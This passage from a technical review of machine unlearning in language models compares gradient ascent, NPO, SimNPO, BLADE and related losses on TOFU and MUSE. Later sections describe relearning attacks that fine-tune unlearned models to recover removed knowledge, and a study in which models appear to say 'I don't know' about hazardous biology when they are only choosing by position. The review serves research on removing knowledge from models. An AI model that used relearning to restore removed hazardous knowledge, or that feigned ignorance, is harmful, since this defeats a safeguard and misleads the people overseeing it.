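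The choice of passages mattered as much as their number. With 32 passages and identical settings, the smallest model's LAMBADA score rose from 37.6% to 45.6% in one run and fell to 2.6% in another. The paper's abstract reports that unlearning sometimes substantially improves a model, but the 8 to 10 point gains the paper highlights are the best of many such runs.

Jang and colleagues also erased eight passages at a time from different kinds of text, always with ten updates. Erasing lists of email addresses lowered the 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on the benchmarks by 0.4 points, while erasing background sections of patents lowered it by 4.5. Patent prose is more like ordinary English than an address list is, so lowering its probability probably interferes more with the model's other abilities.

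Lee and colleagues ran the same method on OPT, another family of open models, and got much worse results.

| Model | Benchmarks, 32 passages forgotten | Dialogue F1 |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125 million parameters | 42.6% → 32.9% | 10.8 → 1.9 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 51.5% → 36.2% | 13.3 → 1.8 |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 53.8% → 37.0% | 13.7 → 1.2 |

Larger OPT models lost more performance, the reverse of the trend in GPT-Neo. This may be because OPT's training data contained fewer duplicates, and the largest OPT model had initially memorised less of the target text, about 70% against 93% for the largest GPT-Neo model. Another possible reason is that ascent overshot its goal, lowering the largest OPT model's memorisation score to 34.1% when unseen text scored 47.7%. Whatever the cause, large size alone does not protect a model's performance during gradient ascent.

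### A benchmark with a known right answer

Unlearning should imitate a model retrained without the unwanted data, but with real training data, that retraining usually takes too much compute. *TOFU*, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), avoids the problem by using invented facts. It consists of 200 made-up authors with 20 questions and answers each, all written by GPT-4. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5 on all 4,000 pairs. The task is then to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. Fine-tuning another copy on only the remaining authors takes little compute, and it shows how a model behaves when it was never trained on the forgotten ones.

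Model utility, one of TOFU's two scores, covers what the model should keep, namely the other invented authors, real authors and general world facts. It is the harmonic mean of nine measurements, so a single very low result reduces it sharply. For example, eight results of 0.6 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.53 but a harmonic mean of 0.08.

Forget quality measures how closely the unlearned model resembles a model trained without data on the forgotten authors. For each question about these authors, the truth ratio divides the average probability of five wrong answers by the probability of a reworded right answer, both corrected for length. Suppose the question is what genre an author writes in, the right answer is historical fiction, and one wrong answer is romance. If the unlearned model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 per token and the wrong ones 0.3 on average,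 the ratio is 0.5, which suggests that it remembers the right answer. A statistical test compares the two models' truth ratios.

The resulting p-value is the forget quality. Higher is better, and a value below 0.05 means the test detects a difference between the two models. The test becomes more sensitive with more questions, so it is harder to pass on the larger forget sets.

Gradient ascent and the three other methods that Maini and colleagues tried did badly. On the 1% task, utility was preserved, but forget quality never rose above 0.01 on Llama and 0.001 on Phi. Training for ten epochs instead of five did not raise any method's forget quality above 0.05. On the larger tasks, some models forgot more, but utility fell sharply. The damage was also greater for knowledge closer to the forgotten material. In one run, the model's answers about the other invented authors deteriorated first,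 those about real authors less, and those about world facts hardly at all.

### What collapse looks like

Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues, in *Negative Preference Optimization*, named this failure catastrophic collapse and tracked it during training on TOFU. Utility quickly drops to zero, while forget quality rises briefly and then falls. The KL divergence from the original model grows rapidly, and the model starts to write gibberish.

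The gibberish is usually repetition. In an example from Maini and colleagues, a model asked about an invented author's future plans began a sensible sentence about a successful series and then wrote "running running running". *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also describes severely repeated tokens as the typical result of gradient ascent. In *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) formally define the end state as one in which the model gives nearly all its probability to one token in almost every context.

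Forget quality eventually falls even though the model no longer recites the facts, because the score measures how closely the model resembles one that never learned them. At first, ascent lowers the probability of the right answer towards what that model would give. With further steps, the right answer becomes far less likely than the wrong ones, and the truth ratio might rise from 0.5 to 5. A model that had never been trained on facts about the author would not make the right answer so unlikely, so the test separates the two models again.

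It is difficult to stop training near the best point. On the 1% task, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then declined drastically. On the 5% and 10% tasks, it never reached 0.05. Zhang and colleagues found that the best time to stop varied greatly between cases and followed no pattern they could identify. Unlike Maini and colleagues, they found that some older methods passed 0.05 on the 1% task. They tested the model after every step of that task, which makes a short peak easier to catch.

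The loss on the unwanted text is a poor guide to when to stop gradient ascent. Yao and colleagues applied ascent on harmful replies to the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model. After about 200 batches, the loss on those replies had risen above 60, but the model still answered harmful prompts with insults and abuse. A high loss means only that those particular replies have become unlikely, and the model can still give other harmful ones.

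Yao and colleagues recommend continuing for three to five times as many batches after the loss has risen sharply. After about 1,000 batches, the model answered the harmful prompts with blank space, but it also answered ordinary questions with nonsense. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, it repeated an answer heading without giving an answer. The recommendation to continue conflicts with Jang and colleagues' rule of stopping as soon as a passage looks unseen, and neither makes plain gradient ascent stable.

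### Why ascent does not undo training

Gradient ascent seems like training run backwards, and researchers often justify it that way. Lee and colleagues worked out what running training backwards would require. Ordinary training subtracts one gradient after another from the starting weights. If the model had skipped the unwanted text at step n, its final weights would be:

retrained weights = trained weights + gradient of the unwanted text at step n + S

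S is the sum, over all steps after step n, of the gradient the model followed minus the gradient it would have followed without the unwanted text. Gradient ascent leaves S out, computes the gradient of the unwanted text at the final weights instead of the weights from step n, and repeats the update many times.

A model with one weight shows how much S can matter. Suppose the weight starts at 0, and a training step on a text moves it halfway to that text's target value. The unwanted text has a target of 8, and two later texts each have a target of 0.

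| Event | Weight |
|---|---|
| Start | 0 |
| After the unwanted text (target 8) | 4 |
| After the first later text (target 0) | 2 |
| After the second later text (target 0) | 1 |
| Retrained model, which skips the unwanted text | 0 |
| Trained model after one ascent step | −2.5 |
| Trained model after two ascent steps | −7.75 |

The unwanted text moved the weight by 4, but later training had already undone 3 of that, which is S, so only 1 was left to remove. The ascent step moves the weight by 3.5 and overshoots the retrained model by 2.5. The second step is larger still, because the weight is now further from the target that ascent is moving away from. Language models use a different loss, under which the push stays roughly constant instead of growing, but the gradient still doesn't show where the retrained model lies.

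Erasing some text can also interfere with keeping the rest when the forget and retain sets are statistically related. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) first considers a forget set drawn at random from the training data. A model that never saw this sample would do as well on it as on any other new text from the same source, so pushing performance on the sample below that level harms performance on new text generally. Even a simple correlation between the two sets can cause interference. In logistic regression, a basic classification model, alternating ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set moved the model further and further from one retrained without the forget set.

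### Terms that hold the model in place

Most methods since 2023 combine ascent with other losses. The additions fall into a few types:

- ordinary likelihood training on the retain set, which Maini and colleagues call gradient difference when it accompanies ascent
- a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the retain set
- likelihood training on a substitute answer to the unwanted prompt, such as "I do not know the answer" or a reply to some unrelated question

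Yao and colleagues use ascent, the KL penalty and unrelated replies together. They found that ordinary training on normal data did not preserve performance well and that the KL penalty worked best. Lee and colleagues' results agree. Their method approximates the missing term S by treating the model as if it saw the unwanted text just before the last training step, which leads to ascent plus a retain loss. With the true next tokens as targets in the retain loss, the largest OPT model scored 42.1% on the benchmarks after unlearning, down from 53.8%, and had a dialogue score of 7.0. With the original model's full next-token distribution as the target, it scored 52.2% on the benchmarks and had a dialogue score of 13.3. The full distribution constrains the probability of every token at a position, not just that of the true next token.

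The retain data should also have the same format as the forget data. Yao and colleagues warn that if the forget data consists of questions and answers and the retain data consists of book passages, the model may learn to write nonsense based on the format alone.

Under good conditions, these terms can confine the damage to one subject. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the first Harry Potter book, then applied ascent to part of it, with the KL penalty on other books. The share of prompts that drew out text from the book fell from 81% to zero, while the quality score for continuing other books hardly changed. The model responded to Harry Potter prompts by repeating a single character, even when the prompts came from parts of the book not used for ascent. This stops the leak, but anyone who tries such a prompt can see that the developer removed something.

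Substitute answers have more mixed effects. After ascent with the KL penalty alone, the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model gave very repetitive replies to harmful prompts, with only 12% of tokens distinct. Also training it to give unrelated replies raised the share of distinct tokens to 83%, but the same change lowered the share from 95% to 24% on Llama-2-7B. Zhang and colleagues report that models trained to answer "I don't know" often give that answer to commonsense questions too.

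The added terms did not prevent collapse on TOFU. Maini and colleagues found that methods with a retain set did better than plain ascent but still produced gibberish after two epochs. Zhang and colleagues found that ascent with a retain loss also peaked at the sixth step on the 1% task and then fell. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) found the 1% task fairly easy, but plain ascent and gradient difference both quickly reduced utility on the 5% and 10% tasks.

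A retain loss can pull back in the contexts it covers, but it doesn't weaken the push from ascent. The earlier two-token model, in which half of every change to the logit of "Paris" in the list of cities carries over to "The capital of France is", makes this concrete. Now let every ascent step come with a likelihood step on the capital sentence:

- After about twenty steps, the probability of "Paris" in the capital sentence settles near 0.5, where the two pushes on its logit cancel.
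- In the list, the logit of "Paris" keeps falling by 0.75 at every step.
- With five times the weight on the retain loss, the capital sentence settles at 0.9, but the logit in the list falls exactly as fast as before.
- In a third context that overlaps with the list by half and with the capital sentence not at all, the logit of "Paris" falls by 0.5 at every step, and nothing stops it.

The retain set constrains the model only on the examples it contains, and the weights keep moving in every direction those examples leave free. Garg and colleagues attribute the weight growth they saw under gradient difference mainly to the ascent term. Yin and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic. In their analysis, the retain loss does make training converge, but to a point where the model is close to collapse.

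Huang and colleagues tested the role of the ascent term more directly. They trained on TOFU with a retain loss and either subtracted the forget-set loss (gradient ascent) or added it (ordinary training by descent). At every weighting they tried, ascent reduced utility more and moved the model further from its starting point than descent did. The model trained by descent stayed stable but forgot nothing.

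### Forgetting too little or losing everything

Newer models show the same instability. In *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on information about 60 invented authors, then tried to remove that information by gradient ascent. After 100 steps, the model still reproduced a planted phrase about each author in about 87% of cases. After 400, 800 and 1,600 steps, it scored zero on all 360 test questions.

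Li, Fan and Zhuang interpret the model's score of zero on questions about forgotten authors as catastrophic collapse. The score could in principle mean perfect forgetting, but the score for the model's written-out reasoning also fell to zero, although their unlearning loss is designed to cover only the final answers. Between 100 and 400 steps, the model went from remembering nearly everything to producing nothing useful on these questions, and they tested no point in between.

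Yin and colleagues measured a model utility of 0.000 for plain gradient ascent and left it out of their comparison of 14 methods. They call gradient ascent a degenerate boundary case and use it only to illustrate how training can go wrong.

Runs that avoid collapse tend to forget too little. *Cascade* (2026) compares unlearned models with the original and a retrained one:

| Model | Probability of the forgotten text | Utility |
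|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.571 |
| Retrained without the text | 0.10 | 0.618 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.66 | 0.571 |
| Gradient difference | 0.70 | 0.576 |

Ascent did not harm utility here, but the model still gave the text more than six times the probability that the retrained model did. Huang and colleagues got similar results on TOFU, where plain ascent barely changed utility, from 0.635 to 0.633, but reached a forget quality of only 0.014.

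Huang and colleagues propose to avoid ascent altogether. They first train the model to memorise the forget set even better, with a KL penalty on the retain set, and then move the original weights in the opposite direction:

new weight = original weight + α × (original weight − weight after memorising)

If memorising moves a weight from 2.0 to 2.3 and α is 4, the new weight is 2.0 − 4 × 0.3, or 0.8. Training uses only descent, so it doesn't tend to diverge. A single calculation afterwards moves the weights in the opposite direction, by an amount that α sets. With α at 4, forget quality on Llama-2-7B was 0.063 and utility was 0.650. With α at 8, forget quality fell back to 0.032, so this method can overshoot too, but trying another α requires no further training. The best version reached a forget quality of only 0.068, just above the threshold for success.

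## Bounded losses for unlearning

Huang and colleagues' method avoids gradient ascent, but most newer unlearning losses keep the direction of gradient ascent and shrink the gradient as the text becomes less likely. *Negative Preference Optimization*, by Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues, introduced the best known of these losses, NPO, which takes its shrinking gradient from DPO.

### DPO without the preferred reply

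Unlearning has no preferred reply, so only the rejected reply's part of DPO's gap g remains. It equals −log r, where r is the text's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model. Zhang and colleagues also multiply the loss by 2/β:

loss = −(2/β) log σ(−β log r) = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is w times the gradient of the text's log-probability, where:

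w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

Training starts at r = 1, so w starts at 1 and the first step matches gradient ascent. As r falls, w falls towards zero at a rate set by the constant β, called the inverse temperature. As β approaches 0, r^β approaches 1 for any r, so w stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

Because r compares the probabilities of whole texts, small drops per token add up. The table shows the weight for a 100-token passage, with the drop per token in nats (natural-log units). A drop of 0.1 nats makes a token about 10% less likely.

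| Average drop per token | A token that began at 0.95 | w, β = 0.1 | w, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 nats | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 nats | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.00009 |
| 0.5 nats | 0.58 | 0.013 | about 10^(−22) |

With β at 1, the push has almost disappeared by the time the typical token's probability falls to 0.86, so greedy decoding would still recite the passage. With β at 0.1, it is nearly gone at 0.58, which is still high enough for a token to rank first. In practice the drop is uneven, because the push on a token's logit is w(1 − p). The tokens that the model is least sure of fall furthest, and a few of them can account for most of the drop. That may be enough to break the recitation, but the rest of the passage stays likely.

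### What the divergence theorem covers

Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO moves away from the original model exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent does in logistic regression, where a classifier chooses between two labels from a weighted sum of its inputs. The theorem assumes that there are no more forget examples than inputs, and that the examples are nearly orthogonal, so changing the score of one hardly affects the others. Training is plain gradient descent on the forget set alone. After t steps, the distance from the original model grows in proportion to t under ascent and to the logarithm of t under NPO.

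With so little overlap, each example behaves much like the two-token model used earlier to compare ascent and unlikelihood. After the same 1,000 steps, NPO would lower the unwanted logit to about −8 with β at 1 and about −53 with β at 0.1, compared with −999 under ascent. For both values of β, the drop grows logarithmically with the number of steps, but a smaller β makes it larger, roughly in proportion to 1/β. A logit of −53 is still far lower than needed to suppress a single token.

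The theorem doesn't apply to language models. Passages of text share words and grammar, so the examples are far from orthogonal, and a network's internal features change during training, while the inputs of a logistic regression are fixed. The distance in the theorem also measures only how far the scores on the forget examples have moved, so it doesn't limit catastrophic collapse, which is damage to other text. And because a logarithm grows without limit, NPO can in principle reach the same end as ascent, only later.

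### A small classifier and 200 invented authors

Zhang and colleagues first tested NPO on artificial data with a small classifier. The forget set had 200 examples and the retain set had 1,000. Retraining took little compute, so they could measure the KL divergence from a retrained model on each set. Every method except training towards random labels came close to the retrained model on the forget set within 1,200 steps. Under ascent, with or without a retain loss, the divergence on the retain set then kept growing. Under NPO with a retain loss, it rose slowly and levelled off. NPO kept its advantage even when forget and retain inputs came from the same distribution, although they chose β by grid search, which favours NPO somewhat.

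They then ran ten epochs of unlearning with Llama-2-7B-chat on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. When forgetting 1% of the authors, NPO reached nearly perfect forget quality. At 5%, only the NPO methods exceeded the 0.05 threshold for forget quality. At 10%, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that stayed above the threshold and kept most of the model's utility. Its wrong answers about the forgotten authors were fluent and had the right form, like those of a model retrained without data on these authors.

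The main comparison shows each method at the epoch with its best forget quality. A developer could not find that epoch without a retrained model for comparison. This matters less for NPO than for ascent, because NPO's forget quality held steady after a few epochs.

The retain loss protected utility and, on the 10% task, also improved forget quality when its weight was raised from 0 to 2. Raising the weight further to 5 made forget quality worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes the facts, and that together they imitate a retrained model. Larger forget sets needed a higher retain weight. With the standard weight, NPO with a retain loss passed the forget quality threshold at 20% and 30%, but reached only about 0.001 at 50%. With a retain weight of 5 for forgetting 50% and 12 for forgetting 90%, forget quality rose above 0.05 and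 utility stayed above 0.55. At 90%, the retain set contains only 20 authors.

Not all later papers reproduce these results. Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, report a forget quality of 0.003 for NPO with a retain loss on the 1% task, lower than the 0.007 for plain ascent. On the 5% task, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, saw utility under NPO fall from 0.76 to 0.11. NPO therefore seems to depend heavily on its settings, and the fading weight doesn't remove the need to tune them.

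### Removing the reference model

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Simplicity Prevails* that the reference model is a weakness of NPO, a problem they call reference model bias. They give two reasons. First, w is close to 1 for every text during the first epoch, because the model has barely moved from its reference. NPO therefore starts as gradient ascent, and most of the loss of utility happens during that epoch.

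The second reason is that a ratio doesn't account for how well the model knew the text to begin with. Two 20-token answers might both now have an average probability of 0.3 per token, though one began at 0.99 and the other at 0.4. With β at 0.1, the weight on the first is 0.17 and the weight on the second is 0.72, so training pushes down the memorised answer less strongly. A retrained model would have seen neither answer, so there is no reason to treat them differently. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, NPO's forget quality on strongly memorised answers was close to zero.

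Their alternative, SimNPO, replaces r with the text's own probability, corrected for length. If q is the geometric mean of the text's token probabilities, the gradient weight is:

w = (1/length) × 2q^β / (1 + q^β)

SimNPO's push fades when the typical token is unlikely in absolute terms, and it is weaker per token for long texts. An optional margin, γ, can make the loss require a larger drop in probability, but this reduces utility. SimNPO only partly solves the first problem. For a memorised text with q at 0.99, the second factor is about 0.995, so apart from the division by length, SimNPO also starts at nearly the full strength of gradient ascent.

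Fan and colleagues tested the losses on TOFU and on MUSE, a benchmark for testing whether a model can forget news articles or the Harry Potter books. All rows except plain ascent include a retain loss or retraining. The three MUSE columns show how well the model answers questions about the material.

| Method | TOFU 5%: forget quality | TOFU 5%: utility | News: knowledge to forget | News: knowledge to keep | Books: knowledge to keep |
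|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 1.00 | 0.62 | 33.3 | 53.8 | 74.5 |
| Ascent | about 10^(−9) | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ascent with retain loss | about 10^(−9) | 0.56 | 31.3 | 28.2 | 0.1 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 56.9 | 37.6 | 23.7 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 44.8 | 39.7 | 48.3 |

The gap between 0.79 and 0.99 on TOFU means little, since the test does not distinguish either model from a retrained one. The results on books are stronger evidence for SimNPO. On news, both losses leave much of the unwanted knowledge in the model (the original scored 62.9) and remove a quarter or more of the knowledge it should keep.

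Other groups disagree with this result and with each other. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) finds that SimNPO often damages utility badly, even with a retain loss, because nothing in it limits how far the model drifts from the original. *BLADE* reports the opposite failure on TOFU, where SimNPO kept utility at about 0.59 but the unlearned models still gave the forgotten answers a probability of about 0.85, compared with 0.12 to 0.17 for retrained models. The findings probably differ because the papers used different settings of β, γ and the retain weight. If so, knowing that the loss has a lower limit helps little in predicting where training will stop.

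### Deciding where the probability goes

NPO and SimNPO push the logits in the same direction as ascent, so the lost probability still spreads over all other tokens in proportion to what they have. The inverted hinge loss, from *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, tries to move it to a single replacement. At each position, p is the probability of the true token and p* is the probability of the most likely other token:

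loss = 1 + p − p*

The loss lies between 0 and 2. Its gradient is p(1 + p* − p) for the true token's logit, −p*(1 + p − p*) for the replacement's, and p_v(p* − p) for the logit of any other token v. The paper prints an extra −1 in the last expression, which must be an error because the gradients have to sum to zero. In the earlier example, where the unwanted token "Paris" has probability 0.6 and "Berlin" is next with 0.3, one step lowers the logit of "Paris" by 0.42 and raises that of "Berlin" by 0.39. The logits of "Madrid" and "Oslo" rise by only 0.024 and 0.006.

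However, the loss keeps changing the other logits once "Paris" is rare. With "Paris" at 0.001 and "Berlin" at 0.749, the push on "Paris" is only 0.002, but the loss still pushes the logit of "Berlin" up by 0.19 and those of "Madrid" and "Oslo" down by 0.15 and 0.04. It reaches its minimum only when "Berlin" has a probability of 1. The paper presents this suppression of the remaining tokens as an advantage. The effect resembles the late stage of gradient ascent, though the push on "Berlin" is about a quarter as large and fades as the probability of "Berlin" approaches 1. There is no reason to expect such confidence in a wrong answer from a model that never saw the passage.

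The loss still worked much better than gradient ascent on the smallest model. The experiments repeated Jang and colleagues' task of erasing 32 passages from GPT-Neo, used a retain loss in every run, and measured perplexity on the Pile.

| Model | Perplexity before | After ascent | After inverted hinge | Dialogue F1 before | After ascent | After inverted hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 17.8 | 54.2 | 18.1 | 9.4 | 5.9 | 10.3 |
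| 1.3 billion | 11.5 | 10.8 | 11.0 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 12.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 10.4 | 17.9 | 10.7 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |

The bounded loss's gentler push made forgetting too slow when training changed only small LoRA matrices. The 1.3-billion-parameter model used all 20 allowed epochs, and its top prediction still matched the text it was meant to forget at 44.6% of positions, well above the level for unseen text. Initializing the LoRA matrices with the parts of the weights that matter most for the forget set and least for the retain set cut training to 13 epochs and the match to 29.6%. On TOFU, this initialization sometimes made forget quality fall again after its peak, so a bounded loss can also overshoot.

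Zhou and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 mark the words in each forget passage that carry the unwanted information, such as a city of birth, and applied the loss only to those words. With NPO as the loss, the model still lost 74% of its utility, and the unmarked words also became less likely, although no loss acted on them. Adding ordinary likelihood training on the unmarked words kept their probabilities stable and slowed the decline in utility.

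Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining damage to the softmax, since the model can lower a token's probability by raising all the other logits. Their final loss replaces the log-probability in NPO with the marked token's logit, measured relative to the reference model's, so the gradient on every other logit is zero. This version kept the most utility of those they compared, with forget quality similar to NPO's. However, subtracting the same amount from every logit satisfies the loss completely without changing any probability, so the method relies on training not reaching that solution.

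### Stopping at a set level of uncertainty

A fading push never quite ends. BLADE, a 2026 method whose bounded gradient came up earlier, uses a loss that does end, at a chosen level of uncertainty. It measures uncertainty by entropy, H, which is zero when the model is certain of the next token and log V when all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. The loss at each position is:

loss = max(0, τ log V − H)

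The constant τ lies between 0 and 1. If τ is 0.5 and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, the gradient at a position is exactly zero once the model is at least as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 358 tokens. The method needs no reference model, and it treats all tokens alike, including the true one.

BLADE combines this loss with strong protection for the retain set. Before each forgetting step, the model takes several fast steps of likelihood training on retain text. The forgetting step includes a penalty if the retain loss exceeds a budget, and the penalty's weight rises quickly after a violation and falls slowly. The experiments on the Harry Potter books replaced one part of the method at a time. The last column is a harmonic mean that is higher when memorisation and knowledge of the books are low and retained knowledge is high.

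| Version | Verbatim memorisation | Retained knowledge | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.000 | 0.658 | 0.823 |
| Entropy loss without a stopping point | 0.003 | 0.604 | 0.780 |
| Gradient ascent as the forget loss | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.160 |
| NPO as the forget loss | 0.997 | 0.662 | 0.009 |
| Full loss, no penalty for exceeding the budget | 0.002 | 0.092 | 0.233 |

The last row shows that a bounded loss can still ruin a model. The loss stops pushing on each position once it reaches the target, but without a penalty to hold down the retain loss, reaching the target badly damaged the shared parameters. The stopping point on its own raised the combined score only slightly, from 0.780 to 0.823.

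NPO failed because it caused almost no forgetting. A long passage's probability ratio falls very quickly, so NPO's push to lower the passage's probability may have faded before the retain steps allowed much change. However, NPO erased the verbatim text of the same books in Fan and colleagues' experiments, so the failure is specific to this combination, not a general failure of NPO.

On TOFU, BLADE's models scored at least 0.80 on a similar combined measure, while a model retrained without the forgotten authors scored 0.66 to 0.68. BLADE scored higher because the measure rewards the lowest possible probability for the forgotten answers. It lowered that probability to between 0.002 and 0.015, about a tenth of the retrained model's or less, which is too low if the goal is to imitate a retrained model.

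### Changing the direction of the update

Two other methods change the direction in which the weights move instead of bounding the forget loss. Pang and colleagues adapt label smoothing to unlearning. They pair each forget text with a few normal texts, which are either similar texts from the retain set or safe replies such as "I don't know". A smoothing rate sets the weight of each text. With two normal texts and a rate of −0.3, the update applies ascent to the forget text with a weight of 1.2 and likelihood training to each normal text with a weight of 0.1. A rate of 0 gives plain ascent.

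The paper predicts less divergence because the likelihood terms can offset part of the ascent direction. But the loss still pushes down the forget text's probability with constant strength, and a negative rate makes that push stronger. The method is therefore closer to ascent with a retain loss on texts matched to each forget text than to NPO.

Its results vary by model. On the 1% TOFU task, forget quality on OPT-2.7B rose from 0.054 under plain ascent to 0.405 with a rate of −4, while utility dropped from 0.485 to 0.475. On Llama-2-7B, no rate did better than plain ascent, which reached 0.007, so the paper's claim that smoothed ascent achieves the best forget quality on all models doesn't hold for Llama. The 1% task also has only 40 questions, so moderate differences in its p-values are not very informative.

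Huang and colleagues justify reversing the memorising step by assuming that a well-trained model is nearly linear for small changes to its weights. As a check, they measured the angles between weight changes and found that the change from memorising pointed almost exactly opposite to the change from NPO, so the reversed change pointed in nearly the same direction as NPO's. The method therefore has a similar effect to NPO but is more stable.

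When Huang and colleagues multiplied the reversal by α = 4 on the MUSE news articles, the model kept nearly all of the knowledge it was meant to retain, scoring 54.9 against 55.2 for the original model. NPO and gradient ascent both scored zero. But the reversal also lowered the score on the knowledge to be forgotten to 1.6, far below the retrained model's 33.1. With α = 1, that score was 29.4, much closer to the retrained model's, but the method still recited somewhat more verbatim text than the retrained model. Developers can choose α after training, whereas they must set β beforehand. The method needs memory for three copies of the weights, compared with two for NPO.

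### Does a fading push slow down a run that uses Adam?

The case for NPO rests on its gradient shrinking during unlearning, but the TOFU experiments used AdamW, a variant of Adam, whose rescaling can cancel that effect. If a gradient shrinks to a tenth of its size and stays there, Adam will eventually take steps as large as before. Zhang and colleagues note that AdamW is scale-invariant to explain why changing the weights of their losses doesn't change the effective learning rate. The same property weakens their explanation of NPO's stability. Their theorem and small-classifier experiment both use plain gradient descent, which doesn't rescale gradients this way.

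How much Adam counteracts the shrinking gradient of a bounded loss depends on the length of the run. With its usual settings, Adam scales each step by a running average of squared gradients over about the last thousand steps. Forgetting 10% of TOFU takes about 125 steps (400 question-answer pairs, batches of 32, ten epochs). If the gradient stayed at full strength for 60 steps and then fell to a tenth, the early gradients would still dominate the average at step 125. The step size would be about 14% of its original value, so Adam would hardly counteract the drop. In a run of 5,000 steps with the same drop after step 60, the early gradients would have faded from the average by the end, and the step size would be back to about 98% of its original value.

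With a retain loss, however, Adam rescales the sum of the two gradients. As the NPO gradient shrinks, the retain gradient makes up more of that sum, so the update shifts towards repairing performance on the retain data, even if its size doesn't change. Within a batch, texts that the model has already forgotten also count for less than the others. Rescaling removes neither effect, and together they may explain why NPO with a retain loss did much better than NPO alone on the larger TOFU tasks.

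The learning rate in the TOFU runs also fell steadily to zero after the first epoch, which slows any method towards the end. This can't explain the difference between the losses, because ascent had the same schedule and still collapsed. The KL divergence on the forget set grew much more slowly under NPO than under ascent, so NPO's shrinking gradient did make a difference in these short runs. Runs of several thousand steps with and without Adam would show whether it does so in general. BLADE's loss is safer in this respect, because its gradient can reach exactly zero, which stays zero when Adam rescales it.

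### Forgetting that stops too early

A loss whose gradient shrinks during unlearning can also stop changing the model before it has forgotten. Yin and colleagues measured this with a margin, the log-probability of the correct token minus that of its strongest competitor, at the point in each answer where the model is least certain. They tested 14 methods, including NPO, SimNPO and seven hardened versions of NPO, on Llama models of three sizes, and compared each result with a model retrained without the authors to be forgotten. In 41 of the 42 combinations of method and size, the correct answer kept a higher margin than under the retrained model. The exception was gradient ascent with a retain loss on the largest model, which lost its general ability in the process.

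They attribute this to overlap between the forget and retain texts. About 44% of the word pairs in the forget questions and answers also occur in the retain set, so the retain loss keeps raising the probability of some of the unwanted tokens. As the push to forget fades, the two forces balance at a point where the correct answer is still too likely, and further training leaves the model there. The proof assumes that the retain loss holds up the probability of the forgotten answers, and a fading push is only one way this can happen. Methods with a constant push, such as ascent with a retain loss, mostly stopped in the same band, so the fade can't be the whole cause.

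A model that stops unlearning early may be easy to restore. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model on 20 of the forgotten questions and answers and tested it on the others. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words, gaps allowed, that an answer shares with the true one. On the smallest model, the 14 methods averaged 0.41 after this attack. Plain NPO scored 0.35, and the seven hardened versions averaged 0.41.

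An answer with the right form and the wrong facts still shares words with the truth, so these scores need a baseline. In *BLADE*'s experiments, a retrained model of the same size scored 0.38 on the same TOFU task without any attack. An average of 0.41 is about what a model with no knowledge of these authors would get, and it doesn't prove that the facts came back. The clearest sign of recovery is the score of 0.58 for one of the hardened versions of NPO. The margins are better evidence that traces of the answers remain, because they compare each model directly with a retrained one.

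Yin and colleagues' remedy continues training with a loss whose gradient depends on how far the margin is above the retrained model's, so it doesn't shrink merely because the token has become unlikely. A KL penalty on unrelated instructions limits the damage to other behavior. The average score after the attack fell from 0.41 to 0.18, but average utility fell from 0.27 to 0.11 under the same evaluation. A score of 0.18 is also well below a retrained model's, so the remedy overcorrects for training that stopped too early.

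It is also unclear whether NPO or SimNPO resists relearning better. When Fan and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on a fifth of the forget set for three epochs, SimNPO's forget quality fell more slowly than NPO's, especially when the attacker used the shortest answers. In Yin and colleagues' attack, NPO held up better, scoring 0.35 against SimNPO's 0.46, but their SimNPO models had forgotten less before the attack began. *BLADE* also weakens when an attacker can fine-tune on the original forget data. Its developers think this is because training stops just past the point of forgetting, which leaves no safety margin.

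### Answers that only look like "I don't know"

A developer who removes dangerous knowledge might want the model to admit that it doesn't know. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this after unlearning with nine methods, by adding a fifth option, E, "I don't know", to the multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology in WMDP-Bio. Models unlearned with ascent, NPO or SimNPO chose it far more often than models unlearned with the other methods.

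The models were choosing option E for its position, not its meaning. When Gu and colleagues replaced its text, "I don't know", with "I like the weather in California", the models chose it about as often. When they put either sentence in a random position, NPO models chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.7%. For SimNPO models, the rates were 20.8% and 19.9%. Random guessing among five options gives 20%.

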